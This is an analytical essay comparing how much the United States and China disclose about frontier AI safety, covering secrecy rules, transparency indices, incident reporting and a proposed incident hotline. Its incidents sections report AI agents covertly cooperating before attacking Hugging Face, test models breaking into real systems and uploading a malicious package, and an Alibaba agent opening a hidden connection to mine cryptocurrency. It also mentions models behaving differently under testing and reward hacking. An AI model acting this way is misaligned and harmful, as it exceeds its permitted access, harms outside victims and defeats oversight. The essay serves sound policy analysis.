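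Secret American orders narrow the difference further. Commerce sent the June letter privately and, as News Times reported, gave no basis for the restrictions. Order No. 841 formally requires more disclosure, because officials who impose an exit ban must tell the person in writing the facts, the reasons, the legal basis and how to seek redress. But they may skip the notice if it could affect national security, which is likely to be a concern in a case about an AI researcher.

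Nobody can yet tell how often officials will use this exception. By 6 November, Hamamoto (2026) had found no detailed implementing rules and no reported case, according to *China Will Restrict Exit for Technology Cases from September 15*, a blog post for a Japanese company that sells compliance software. Chong Ja Ian, a political scientist at the National University of Singapore, told AFP that outsiders will learn how China applies its "wide remit" only from actual cases (*China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'*, The New Indian Express, 2026).

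The rules are also converging because China adopted its own version of the deemed export rule in October 2025, covering technology given to a foreigner inside China. The rule was part of a package mainly about rare earths, which China then suspended until 10 November 2026. As of 6 November, Hamamoto had seen no notice of an extension. Even if the rule is now in force, it probably doesn't cover AI tests, but officials could use it as a model for other technologies.

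The American engineer is still freer than the Chinese one. The American can resign and criticise the government's order the next day while keeping the company's technical secrets, but a Chinese engineer who resigns cannot be sure which facts are safe to repeat.

The mirror argument's conclusion is therefore strongest for attack transcripts and for access to a model that a government has restricted. In these cases, both engineers may need their government's permission, and neither is likely to get it before the meeting ends. The conclusion is much weaker for unpublished scores, because an American manager can give a definite answer by email, while a Chinese manager can remove only the company's objection.

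## How much each side discloses in practice

American and Chinese law both allow developers to publish more than they usually do, so the gap between the two sides depends on company habits as well as the law. Two groups have each applied one scoring method to both Chinese and Western developers. One group placed DeepSeek almost level with OpenAI, while the other placed it far behind.

### Two scorecards

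The Foundation Model Transparency Index measures how much a company tells the public about its main model, from the training data to the number of users. The newest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, December 2025), scored 13 companies on 100 indicators worth one point each. Of these indicators, 34 concern what went into the model, 30 the model itself, and 36 its use after release. Two people scored each indicator separately. The companies could then correct the results, which raised scores by almost ten points on average.

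The other scorecard, the *AI Safety Index* (2026), grades safety practice. It comes from the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from AI. Seven outside experts, including Stuart Russell of Berkeley and Yi Zeng of Renmin University in Beijing, graded nine companies in six areas, using evidence on 37 indicators up to 3 June 2026.

| Company | Transparency index, 2025 (out of 100) | Safety index, 2026 (out of 4.3) | Safety index grade for information sharing |
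|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 46 | 2.66 | B+ |
| OpenAI | 35 | 2.28 | B- |
| Google | 41 | 2.01 | B- |
| Meta | 31 | 1.32 | D+ |
| Z.ai (China) | Not scored | 0.88 | D |
| Alibaba (China) | 26 | 0.87 | D |
| xAI | 14 | 0.65 | D |
| DeepSeek (China) | 32 | 0.47 | D- |
| Mistral (France) | 18 | 0.33 | D- |

A company's nationality predicts little about its score in the transparency index. American companies have the top score, IBM's 95, and the two lowest, 14 each for xAI and the image company Midjourney. American companies do score higher on average, and Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the project's own summary, attributes this to their disclosures about how people use the models, what effects the models have, and who is accountable for them. In the safety index, the three leading American companies are well ahead of everyone else, but Mistral and xAI do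 no better than the Chinese companies.

The transparency index's method may lower Chinese companies' scores somewhat. Seven developers, none of them Chinese, wrote their own reports for the index, and companies that did so scored considerably higher. Baidu and 01.AI declined to take part, and Zhipu (now Z.ai) did not reply. For DeepSeek and Alibaba, Wan and colleagues searched public documents instead, and a Chinese-speaking author read the material that was not in English. An AI agent ran a parallel search. For Alibaba, the agent found more than the human team on 16 indicators and less on another 16, which suggests that even a careful reader can miss a lot. But Anthropic didn't submit a report either, and it outscored every other developer in the table. The scores also describe models from spring 2025, such as DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o3.

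The safety index is more recent but relies more on judgement, since each expert decides how to weight each indicator. Half of the ten indicators for information sharing concern voluntary schemes: reporting to the G7 (China is not a member), the EU's code of practice, safety commitments that companies made in Seoul in 2024, the institute's own questionnaire, and a public statement calling for a ban on superintelligence. Signing that statement reveals nothing about a model. Alibaba, DeepSeek, xAI and Mistral did not answer the questionnaire, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). Z.ai (Zhipu) did, a year after ignoring the other index, and the reviewers thought it more transparent than its Chinese peers.

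The institute gave the reviewers a guide to Chinese regulation so that they would not judge Chinese companies by American customs. The institute admits that it often cannot tell whether a company does little safety work or just discloses little of it.

The two results are compatible because the indices measure different things. DeepSeek discloses a fair amount about its models but very little about their dangers.

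### Safety tests

Leading American developers publish a *model card* with each major model, which describes what it can do, how the company tested it for dangerous abilities, and what safeguards it has. As of late 2026, Free Systems' online collection *Model Cards* has cards from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta for models as recent as OpenAI's Astra and Anthropic's Fable 5.1. Anthropic's card for its two Claude 4 models ran to 122 pages, 36 of them on the most serious risks, according to an index by the Future of Life Institute (2025).

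Readers still have to trust the companies, because none of the nine in the 2026 safety index had run a controlled experiment on whether its flagship model helps people cause real harm, and almost none had a truly independent review of its tests. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that developers of leading models rarely report results on standard tests of responsible behaviour, such as fairness and privacy.

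All three Chinese companies got an F for risk assessment because the reviewers found little or nothing to assess. Mistral also got an F, and xAI got a D-. But the reviewers credited Alibaba with disclosing more than its peers about how often its models misbehave. In September 2025, eight months after releasing R1, DeepSeek published a safety evaluation of the model as a supplement to its paper in *Nature*.

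Company grades miss much of the testing in China, because state institutes and nonprofits also test models. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), which belongs to the industry ministry, rated 15 coding models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu in July 2025. It judged two to be high risk, nine medium, three low and one "controllable", according to *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* in ChinAI, a newsletter by the American political scientist Jeffrey Ding. Ding adds that CAICT reports most results anonymously. For example, it said that harmful answers from one Chinese reasoning model rose by 200 percent when testers tried to manipulate it, but did not name the model. The UK institute's Zero Energy report, by contrast, identifies the model as GPT-6.2 Astra.

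*How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) lists CAICT, Shanghai AI Laboratory and BAAI among the Chinese bodies that have tested models. Some of this work resembles Western tests for catastrophic risks, such as checking whether a model could help someone make a dangerous chemical, though its quality is sometimes unclear. A Chinese organisation can evidently publish alarming results about AI. Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation, runs a public platform that monitors the risks of leading models. In August 2026 it announced that the platform's risk scores had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold, according to its newsletter, *AI Safety in China*.

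The two sides also test for different things. A CAICT comparison, summarised in Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*, found that foreign evaluations emphasise extreme risks and malicious intentions, while Chinese ones focus on whether models comply with domestic laws, policies and values. People at Shanghai's World AI Conference (WAIC) in 2026 similarly told the Asia Society that Chinese laboratories generally treat safety as a matter of compliance and that regulators concentrate on content (*Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, 2026). Several also argued that American chip controls leave Chinese companies with less computing power for tests. A Chinese developer that publishes no biology results may therefore have none to disclose.

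### Safety frameworks

A safety framework is a company's written plan for dangerous AI abilities, describing which test results would worry the company and how it would respond. Of the nine companies in the 2026 index, five have published one (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI) and four have not (DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba and Mistral).

Seventeen Chinese companies have made voluntary safety commitments through an industry alliance, according to China Daily. The index gave companies without frameworks a little credit for commitments of this kind, although one reviewer called them generic. In September 2026, a government standards committee issued the third version of a national AI safety framework, which gives companies guidance but does not describe what any of them does.

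The American frameworks have serious weaknesses. They rarely set numerical thresholds, and Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped earlier promises to pause development. Outsiders could see these changes because the companies publish each new version of their frameworks. If a Chinese company quietly relaxed its internal rules, outsiders would not know.

The same secrecy can hide improvements, so Chinese companies may be doing more about safety than they put in writing. Concordia AI's autumn briefings mention that Z.ai released its GLM-5.3 model in stages, that ByteDance set up a safety department, and that Moonshot AI restricted its Kimi model's help with cyberattacks.

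### Weights and training methods

Publishing weights gives outsiders the most complete access to a model, and Chinese companies do far more of it than American ones. The best Chinese models are generally open, while the best American models are closed. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that on 1 September 2026 the four highest-ranked models in the world were closed and the next four were open, and it puts the open models about four months behind the closed ones.

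The pattern was less clear by late 2026. Mozilla notes that a major American laboratory had returned to releasing open weights over the summer. In China, Z.ai's staged release suggests that some developers are growing more careful. The Chinese government also introduced new AI export controls in the autumn, though Concordia AI's analysts concluded that the controls would not end open-weight releases.

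American companies have also kept some of their strongest models from the general public, though sometimes only briefly and under government pressure. OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to trusted partners at the government's request, then opened it to everyone about two weeks later, on 9 July, according to *New Model Releases From OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Meta* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026). OpenAI has not released the model's weights.

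Open weights let the other side check a developer's claims. When CAISI tested DeepSeek V4, it ran the model on rented American chips and reproduced DeepSeek's reported score on a set of graduate-level science questions. CAISI then estimated that the best Chinese models were about eight months behind the best American ones. DeepSeek acknowledged a gap of three to six months in its own paper, according to *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank. A Chinese institute cannot run the same kind of check on OpenAI's published results.

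A company can publish a model's weights without disclosing how it made the model or what it knows about the risks. Stanford University (2025) warns that open developers can still be opaque about computing power, risk assessment and use, and names DeepSeek, Alibaba and Meta as examples. None of the 16 notable open releases that Mozilla examined came with a full account of the training data.

Chinese companies also tend to publish more about training methods. DeepSeek disclosed the number and type of chips it used for its V3 model and the hours they ran, and it described the method behind R1 in enough detail for others to imitate it. OpenAI has withheld comparable details of its leading models since GPT-4 in 2023, citing competition and safety. In the transparency index, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI each scored three points or fewer out of 34 for disclosing what went into their models. OpenAI,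 Google and xAI also scored zero for disclosing basic information such as a model's size and architecture.

Some Chinese publications concern safety. One of Concordia AI's October briefings covers how DeepSeek discourages its agents from *reward hacking*, which means getting credit for a task without really doing it.

### Duties to publish

These habits partly reflect what regulators require. California, the EU and China all make developers document their models, but they differ in who can read the documents.

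| Rules | What the public gets | What only officials get |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | A safety framework, and a report with each new leading model | Incident reports; summaries of risks from models used inside the company |
| EU rules for general-purpose models | A summary of the training content | Technical documentation, full safety reports, incident reports |
| Chinese filing system | Lists of registered services, and short descriptions of some algorithms | Security assessments, test questions and results, incident reports |

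California's SB 53 produces the most useful public documents. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish their frameworks and, with each new leading model, summarise their assessment of catastrophic risks and say how far outside evaluators took part. They may black out trade secrets and anything that would endanger public safety or national security. They must report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency services office within 15 days, or warn an appropriate authority within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. The incident reports are exempt from public records requests, but the office must publish an anonymous annual summary from 2027.

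In the EU, any company offering a general-purpose model has had to publish a summary of its training content since August 2025. Companies have until August 2027 to do this for models that were on the market before August 2025. Developers of the most powerful models must also assess serious risks and report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office. A voluntary code of practice explains how to do this. Companies that follow it send the AI Office a safety framework and a detailed report on each model. They have to publish only summaries, and only if doing so would help reduce the risk. The rules are lighter for some open models, and they also apply to Chinese companies that sell in Europe. No Chinese developer was among the code's first signatories in August 2025, and Meta refused to sign.

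China's filing system covers AI services that can influence public opinion. Before launch, a company assesses its own service and submits the results to the cyberspace authority. Under the national standard, the company must build a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, mainly about illegal or harmful content, and draw at least 1,000 for a test. At least 90 percent of the answers must be acceptable. The authority publishes the names of approved services but not their assessments. Outsiders have never seen the test results that Chinese regulators hold for hundreds of services, though few of those results would be relevant to cyberattacks or biological weapons.

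Chinese rules also require companies to report illegal content and misuse by users to the authorities. Regular adversarial testing of the most advanced models is not compulsory, according to Zhang Linghan, a Chinese law professor, in an interview described in Ding's newsletter. China relies mainly on researchers' ethics and prompt reports to the government to regulate such models. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23* explains that a new article on AI in China's Cybersecurity Law didn't change this, since it creates no binding duties for developers.

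The United States is less transparent at the federal level. In August 2026 the White House announced a framework for evaluating advanced models but decided not to release it, according to *OpenAI Agents’ Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026). *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that the Super Intelligence Force, a federal task force, assigned the job of setting up incident reporting only in October.

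### Incidents

American companies disclosed a series of failures in the summer of 2026. OpenAI admitted that its agents had attacked Hugging Face in July. Hiscott and colleagues describe further details showing that the agents had been communicating and cooperating beforehand. Between 30 July and 9 September, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its models broke into real systems during cybersecurity tests. The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected the models to the internet. In one case, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software library. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) concludes that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real.

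Meta and Google then confirmed that their models had also entered real companies' systems during tests, according to CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026) and The Indian Express' *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (2026).

These disclosures were partly due to circumstance, since the attacks had outside victims who might have spoken first. OpenAI had told the Future of Life Institute that no written policy required it to notify any outside body of an incident. American companies also share some information only with each other. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI have an agreement, run by their industry association, the Frontier Model Forum, to tell each other about threats, vulnerabilities and worrying abilities. In February 2026 the association announced that members had shared such information, but did not say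 what it was or who had shared it.

American companies also publish regular reports on how criminals and foreign governments misuse their products. OpenAI issued nine between February 2024 and February 2026. Both Anthropic and OpenAI have reported on Chinese groups, so Chinese officials can read the findings the companies chose to publish.

The closest Chinese equivalent to the summer's disclosures comes from Alibaba. Researchers reported in a technical paper that an agent called ROME had opened a hidden connection to an outside computer during training and diverted processors to mine cryptocurrency. The safety index's reviewers thought Alibaba had dealt properly with the agent's unauthorised behaviour. But the admission was a short passage in a long paper, which reported no outside victim. When DeepSeek left a database containing users' chats open to the internet in January 2025, the public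 learned of it from Wiz, a foreign security company.

Chinese authorities issued several public warnings in 2026 about OpenClaw, a popular AI agent, according to Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*. The warnings alerted users to the product's dangers but did not report what had gone wrong inside a Chinese laboratory.

No Chinese company seems to have announced that its model hacked another organisation during a test. Secrecy could explain this, because companies report serious incidents to officials, who may classify them. There may also have been nothing to report, since the American incidents happened while very capable models were attacking simulated targets, and Chinese models are several months behind. Or incidents may have happened without anyone noticing, since a company that runs fewer tests and keeps fewer logs will catch fewer of them.

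The evidence fits the second and third explanations at least as well as the first. The reviewers found almost no published testing for dangerous abilities at the three Chinese companies, and the ROME paper shows that Chinese researchers can publicly describe an embarrassing failure. If the gap is four to eight months, then by spring 2027 Chinese models should be about as capable as the American models that escaped in summer 2026. If Chinese companies still report nothing by mid-2027, a lack of ability will no longer be a good explanation.

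### The China AI Safety and Development Association

China presents the China AI Safety and Development Association as its counterpart to the British and American testing bodies. It launched in February 2025, on the sidelines of the AI summit in Paris. Singer and colleagues describe it as a coalition of existing institutions, including Tsinghua University, Shanghai AI Laboratory, CAICT and BAAI. Its leading figures include Andrew Yao and Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister. The association has a phone number and address at Tsinghua.

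The association represents China in international discussions and advises the government, but as of June 2025 it did not appear to be set up to test models itself, unlike its supposed counterparts. Its leaders claim government support, which Singer and colleagues find credible, though they could not establish its exact relationship with the government. Western institutes had already begun joint testing when the association launched, and it was unclear whether China would take part, according to DigiChina's *What do we know about China’s new AI safety institute?*.

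The Chinese association's public record consists mostly of events and statements. In July 2025 it hosted the first plenary session on AI safety at the World AI Conference, where the head of a major state-affiliated think tank warned that people could misuse AI to make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, according to Concordia AI's *Special Edition*. The association appears not to have published a model evaluation under its own name since then. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* stresses the obstacles the association faces in turning its ambitions into influence. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* predicts that a new world AI organisation proposed by China will replace the association as the country's main body for engaging abroad.

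Anyone who wants Chinese test results would do best to ask the association's members, particularly CAICT and Shanghai AI Laboratory. An American delegation that treats the association as China's equivalent of CAISI will meet well-connected people who may have no results of their own to share.

### Where the gap is large, small or reversed

| What a side could disclose | Who publishes more | Size of the gap in late 2026 |
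|---|---|---|
| Companies' tests for dangerous abilities | Americans | Large for Anthropic, OpenAI and Google; small for xAI |
| Safety frameworks | Americans | Large |
| Model weights | Chinese | Large |
| Model design and training methods | Chinese | Moderate, mostly because of DeepSeek |
| Training data | Neither | Small |
| News of incidents | Americans | Large in public; unknown in what actually happened |
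| Results from government testers | British | Small between China and the United States on their own companies' models, since CAICT hides most names and CAISI publishes little |

The disclosures compared in the table are not equally valuable. With money and a few weeks, an American tester who has a Chinese model's weights can learn most of what a missing model card would have contained about the model's abilities. A Chinese tester who reads a 122-page card learns what the American company found and chose to print, and cannot repeat the most important tests. But nobody can tell from the weights whether a model escaped during training or what its developer would do if it did.

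## Whether the limits prevent a two-way exchange

Both sides have real secrecy rules, but both also withhold information the rules would let them share, so it is not obvious that the rules are what limits the exchange. The rules are the obstacle only if a useful exchange about AI safety requires information they cover, nobody can lawfully release that information, and the people who hold it would share it if they could. If useful information lies outside the rules or can be lawfully released, the two sides could begin a useful exchange without changing the rules, and repealing them would not help if the people who hold the information would still withhold it.

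### What rivals can safely work on together

In *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) looked for safety research that rivals could share without hurting themselves. They worry that joint work could make the most advanced AI more capable, and so more dangerous, or help the rival catch up. It could also expose secrets unrelated to AI, such as the weak points of a country's digital infrastructure, or give a partner a chance to commit sabotage, for example by hiding a backdoor in shared software.

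They then applied these worries to four areas of work.

| Area | What the partners would do | Main dangers |
|---|---|---|
| Verification methods | Develop ways to check claims about a model or data centre | Inspectors might learn about hardware and security; a partner might build in a way to cheat |
| Shared protocols | Agree on written procedures and definitions | Countries might push standards that favour their own companies |
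| Shared infrastructure | Build common software or computing clusters | A partner might tamper with it or use it to build something dangerous |
| Evaluation | Develop or run tests together | Partners might learn how to get more out of a model, or gain access to the model itself |

They judge verification methods and shared protocols easier for rivals than infrastructure and evaluation, though they don't advise against trying the harder areas.

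Verification works well under these limits because it checks a claim that someone has already made. If a developer announces that it trained a model on a particular set of texts, a verifier only confirms or refutes the announcement, whereas an evaluator who investigates the training data may discover something new. The partners can also decide beforehand how much an inspector will see. Bucknall and colleagues compare this with the Open Skies Treaty, which let countries fly unarmed observation planes over each other's territory. The planes carried only certified sensors with an agreed resolution, and the observed country could inspect the plane first or supply its own.

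Protocols do well because they put into writing what all the partners already know, so nobody has to touch anyone else's model.

Tests for dangerous abilities are harder to share because testers try to draw out the most a model can do, and sharing their methods may help others improve their models. For example, researchers found that telling a model to "think step by step" improved its performance on many tasks, and some developers now build that instruction into their products. A precise score for a dangerous ability also gives a target to anyone who wants that ability. Bucknall and colleagues see much less risk in joint tests for false or biased answers, or in research on why tests give unreliable results.

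The engineer and the professor in Dubai could therefore do a fair amount with the imitation-network test without sharing logs. They could agree on how well defended the network should be, how many attempts the model gets, and whether anyone is guarding the network during the attack. Each side would then test its own models at home. Neither country's export rules restrict much of this.

Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, suggested another subject at a Brookings event in October, according to China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026). He wants technical exchanges on how to build test environments that contain a model, and on how to test models that behave differently once they recognise a test. American companies had containment failures in the summer of 2026. Telling Chinese developers which configuration mistake connected a model to the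 internet would help them avoid the same accident but do little to help them build a stronger model.

### What the two countries' documents have in common

A second study, *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025), examined policy through 44 government and company documents collected in April 2024, 30 of them Chinese and 14 American. Researchers fluent in Chinese and English read the documents line by line and picked out 430 passages about AI risks or ways of governing them. They then graded how far the two countries agreed on each subject.

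Agreement was strong on telling users how a system works, making systems reliable, using AI to improve safety, and consulting people from industry and universities. It was moderate on dangerous abilities, evaluations and adversarial testing. It was weak on information disclosure, which is a discouraging sign for information exchange between the two countries.

The two sides also agree less on dangerous abilities than the grade suggests. American documents assess chemical weapons risk by how much an AI model adds to what a malicious person could already do. CAICT first filed hazardous chemicals under "content security", alongside gambling and pornography, and later renamed the category. Two institutes could therefore exchange "chemical risk" scores that measure different things.

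Siddiqui and colleagues recommend that the two governments discuss which abilities to test for, what thresholds should alarm them, and how to keep advanced models away from criminals and terrorists. This is mostly compatible with the view of Bucknall and colleagues, who put evaluation among the harder areas, because governments can agree that a model shouldn't be able to break into a power station without telling each other how they test for that.

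Siddiqui and colleagues didn't calculate a formal measure of how consistently they had graded the passages, though two of them judged each case of overlap separately. Of the 189 American passages, 161 came from the executive branch, many of them from President Biden's 2023 order on AI, which Trump revoked in January 2025. Agreement in published documents also shows negotiators only where conversation will be easy. Siddiqui and colleagues acknowledge that the common ground may not be where talks would be most valuable.

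The two studies also aren't fully independent of each other, because Saad Siddiqui was a lead author of both. He works for the Safe AI Forum, which organises the International Dialogues on AI Safety.

### What would still be missing

Someone who blames the rules can answer that the topics they leave open matter little. Neither government worries much about the definition of an incident. Each wants to know whether the other has a model it can't control, and the answer is in test results, transcripts and internal reports, which the rules do cover. Ideally, verification would let one side prove a claim without handing over the evidence behind it. But Bucknall and colleagues admit that methods for proving things about large language models are badly underdeveloped, and that methods for checking how much computing power a developer has used are still at an early stage.

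Whether the limits prevent a two-way exchange depends on its purpose. The rules cover nearly everything of interest for comparing how dangerous the newest unreleased models are. But much of the information needed to prevent accidents, or to avoid mistaking an accident for an attack, can already be shared.

American and Chinese researchers do publish AI safety work together. Bucknall and colleagues found that in 2017 China overtook Britain as the country whose researchers most often co-write AI safety papers with Americans. China has kept that place, although complete figures stop at 2022. Most American safety papers have no foreign co-author. The figures cover only work meant for publication, so they don't show whether researchers also share unpublished results. They also predate China's recent tightening of its secrecy and espionage laws.

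### What Washington told Moscow

Cold War governments released parts of much more dangerous secrets. In the early 1960s the United States shared with the Soviet Union basic designs for *permissive action links*, locks that stop anyone from setting off a nuclear weapon without authorisation. Bucknall and colleagues say this was possible because both governments saw the benefit of preventing an accidental war, and because the early locks were simple enough for the Americans to explain without revealing how the weapons worked.

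The second reason stopped applying once locks were built more closely into the weapon. When China asked for help with them in the early 1990s, the Clinton administration reportedly refused for fear of revealing too much about American warheads.

In 1988 the two superpowers went further with the Joint Verification Experiment. American scientists measured a Soviet nuclear explosion at the Semipalatinsk test site in Kazakhstan, and Soviet scientists measured an American one in Nevada. They wanted to compare ways of checking compliance with a 1974 treaty that capped underground tests at 150 kilotons. Each team put instruments in the ground near the other country's bomb and learned the size of the explosion but not how the bomb was built. The teams measured the shock wave under procedures meant to keep their instruments from picking up signals that could reveal the design. Both countries ratified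 the treaty in 1990.

So a government can release part of a secret and keep the rest, even when the subject is nuclear weapons. There are lawful ways to release AI information too, including company consent, BIS licences and the Chinese provision for giving state secrets to foreign bodies, so the premise that none exist is false in its general form. The precedents can't show how often officials will approve a release, and the United States normally refuses to release military technical data to China. For other information the difficulty is often time, since a licence that takes a month doesn't help someone who has to answer a question during a conversation.

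Sharing safety techniques is harder for AI than it was in the nuclear cases, partly because some AI techniques resemble the later locks more than the early ones. Bucknall and colleagues mention reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers train a model on people's judgements of its answers. This makes models both better behaved and more useful, so a developer cannot share the technique without also sharing the performance gain.

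The other difference is that the governments that released the nuclear information owned it, whereas most information about American AI models belongs to companies. American officials would risk breaching trade-secret law by giving it to Beijing on their own authority, while a company could disclose its own information more easily if it were willing.

### Whether the parties want to share

Apart from the secrecy rules, distrust is the most obvious reason a two-way exchange might not happen. On 8 September 2026 the NSA and two other American agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba, of "malicious campaigns" to copy American models by distillation. The agencies thought the Chinese government had probably known about the campaigns. China called the accusation "groundless" (Lim and Kok, 2026, *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system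 for AI safety*).

In Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026), an unnamed American official described the copying as Washington's main explanation for China's progress, while two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

The accusation makes it harder to exchange test results. Transcripts are the material a company would use for distillation, so an American developer now has a reason to withhold even harmless ones. The accused companies also employ many of the engineers who know the strongest Chinese models. An American laboratory that invited these engineers to a technical exchange would be hosting people whose employers its own government had accused of theft.

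American officials also want to keep their lead, and some think the talks depend on it. In May, Bessent told CNBC, "I do not think we would be having the same discussions" if China were ahead, according to the Taiwan-based news site Domino Theory. Chris McGuire, who worked on chip controls under Biden, told Politico that Washington should pair narrow safety talks with tighter controls because China would use the talks to seek concessions. Anthropic made the related argument that if Chinese models caught up, companies in both countries would rush their releases and test less. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers, so it has a commercial interest in this argument.

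Paul Triolo, a consultant at the DGA Group, replied that Chinese officials will be less willing to discuss safety with people who publicly describe their industry as built on theft and loopholes. Sebastian Mallaby of the Council on Foreign Relations suggested loosening chip controls in return for a safety pact. The Trump administration instead excluded chips from the September talks, as US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer said at the time, and tightened the controls again three days before the Shenzhen summit.

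Lim and Kok report that the Chinese government takes part in safety talks but objects to measures that could stop it from catching up. George Chen of the Asia Group, an American consultancy, told them that China sees a "zero sum" American attitude as the main problem. Chinese officials can easily find support for that view in American calls for a slowdown. On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay that urged developers to slow down for safety's sake and warned that a Chinese lead would gravely endanger the world. Officials in Beijing could see agreeing on danger thresholds as a first step towards agreeing to stay behind.

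The American lead may be shrinking. China Daily cites a Bloomberg Intelligence estimate that the best Chinese models scored about 3 percent below their American rivals in early October, down from 15 percent earlier in the year. Benchmark percentages are a crude measure, and CAISI had estimated a gap of about eight months. But if the Bloomberg estimate is roughly right, Bessent's condition for talking is less firmly met than it was.

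The parties have not published even some information that no rule covers, which is good evidence that something besides secrecy law is holding them back. Neither government needs a licence, a company's consent or a declassification order to publish its own view of what counts as a reportable AI incident. Ten weeks after agreeing to report such incidents to each other, neither had done so. DeepSeek has not published a safety framework, though no known law stops it. However, ten weeks is short by diplomatic standards, and officials may be negotiating the definition of an incident in private.

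Many of the scientists would plausibly share more if they were allowed to, since they write joint papers, sign joint statements and keep coming to unofficial talks. But their employers, who own most of what they know, mostly show no sign of wanting to share more.

Rules and distrust are hard to separate completely. Governments wrote many of the rules out of distrust, and a scientist who says nothing because of a rule appears to be hiding something. Relaxing a rule could therefore build some trust, even if the rule wasn't the main obstacle.

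### The incident channel

The channel for AI incidents that Trump and Xi agreed on in September is the best current test of whether the limits prevent a two-way exchange, since it requires little of either country and both presidents have endorsed it. Bessent proposed it in New York on 20 September, five days before the White House announced the deal. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, he wanted each country to tell the other about AI incidents serious enough to count as national security events. He presented it as a way to communicate, not a treaty.

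The published terms for the channel are one sentence in the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) and one in the Chinese statement. Neither defines an incident. In a November speech, Bessent described alerts about "serious incidents" but left out the reference to national security.

The difference in wording affects which incidents Beijing could claim a warning about. The attack on Hugging Face by 700 OpenAI agents in July was plainly serious, and Chinese developers publish their models on that site, but it is arguable whether the attack threatened China's national security. When Anthropic's Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository, programmers in any country could in principle have downloaded it, but an official might reasonably have waited to see whether anyone in China did before warning Beijing.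 The OpenAI model that entered a Medicare statistics service affected Australia, so Beijing might have had no claim to a warning under either wording.

Public statements were equally vague about staffing, and EconoTimes noted in mid-November that they didn't say who would run the channel or what either government should do after an alert. Bessent and Greer led the September talks for the United States, and Vice-Premier He Lifeng and the trade negotiator Li Chenggang led them for China. Trade and finance officials can set up a channel, but other people will have to run it who can interpret server logs at any hour and are authorized to call the other side. The companies, which would usually be the first to know of an incident, have no announced role. Manoj Harjani, a researcher at the S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies in Singapore, told Lim and Kok that this is a key gap.

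Christopher LaRoche and Kyle Chan draw different lessons from the missing details. LaRoche fears that one side could mistake an accident for an attack, and cites Cold War contacts between Washington and Moscow as an example of crisis communication. According to EconoTimes's summary of his article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, the United States and China have neither criteria for giving notice nor a common understanding of how to respond. Chan would not settle such questions first. China Daily reports that he proposed "selective sharing", in which the two sides start with limited, non-sensitive information about worrying incidents, some of it already public, and add to it over time.

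LaRoche is right that a warning without agreed criteria could confuse the person who receives it. Chan's proposal offers a way to write those criteria. Officials could take the Hugging Face attack and the four Anthropic incidents, whose main facts are public, and ask each other whether they would have called, when, and what they would have done next. They could do this without revealing secrets or trusting each other first. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua's CISS made a similar point about the channel as a whole, telling Lim and Kok that it only requires both sides to acknowledge shared vulnerabilities.

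The presidents' meeting in Shenzhen added little detail. Trump told NBC that he and Xi wanted at least "minimum guardrails" but hadn't discussed what those were, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). He rejected global regulation of AI the same day, Euronews reported in *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

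### Earlier hotlines

Direct lines between the United States and China have often failed when they were needed. Lim and Kok recall that in 1999, after American planes bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade by mistake, US officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts. American diplomats had the same trouble in the first hours after a US spy plane and a Chinese fighter collided in 2001. In February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after the US Air Force shot down a Chinese balloon.

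Secrecy law doesn't explain these failures, because the Americans were calling to explain themselves and the Chinese officials only had to listen. A common explanation is that Chinese officials don't speak to foreigners in a crisis until the leadership has decided what to say, and that refusing a call is a way of showing anger. If so, the AI channel needs people in Beijing with standing permission to answer. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the two governments also agreed in September to speed up work on military crisis communications, which gives a little reason to hope for this.

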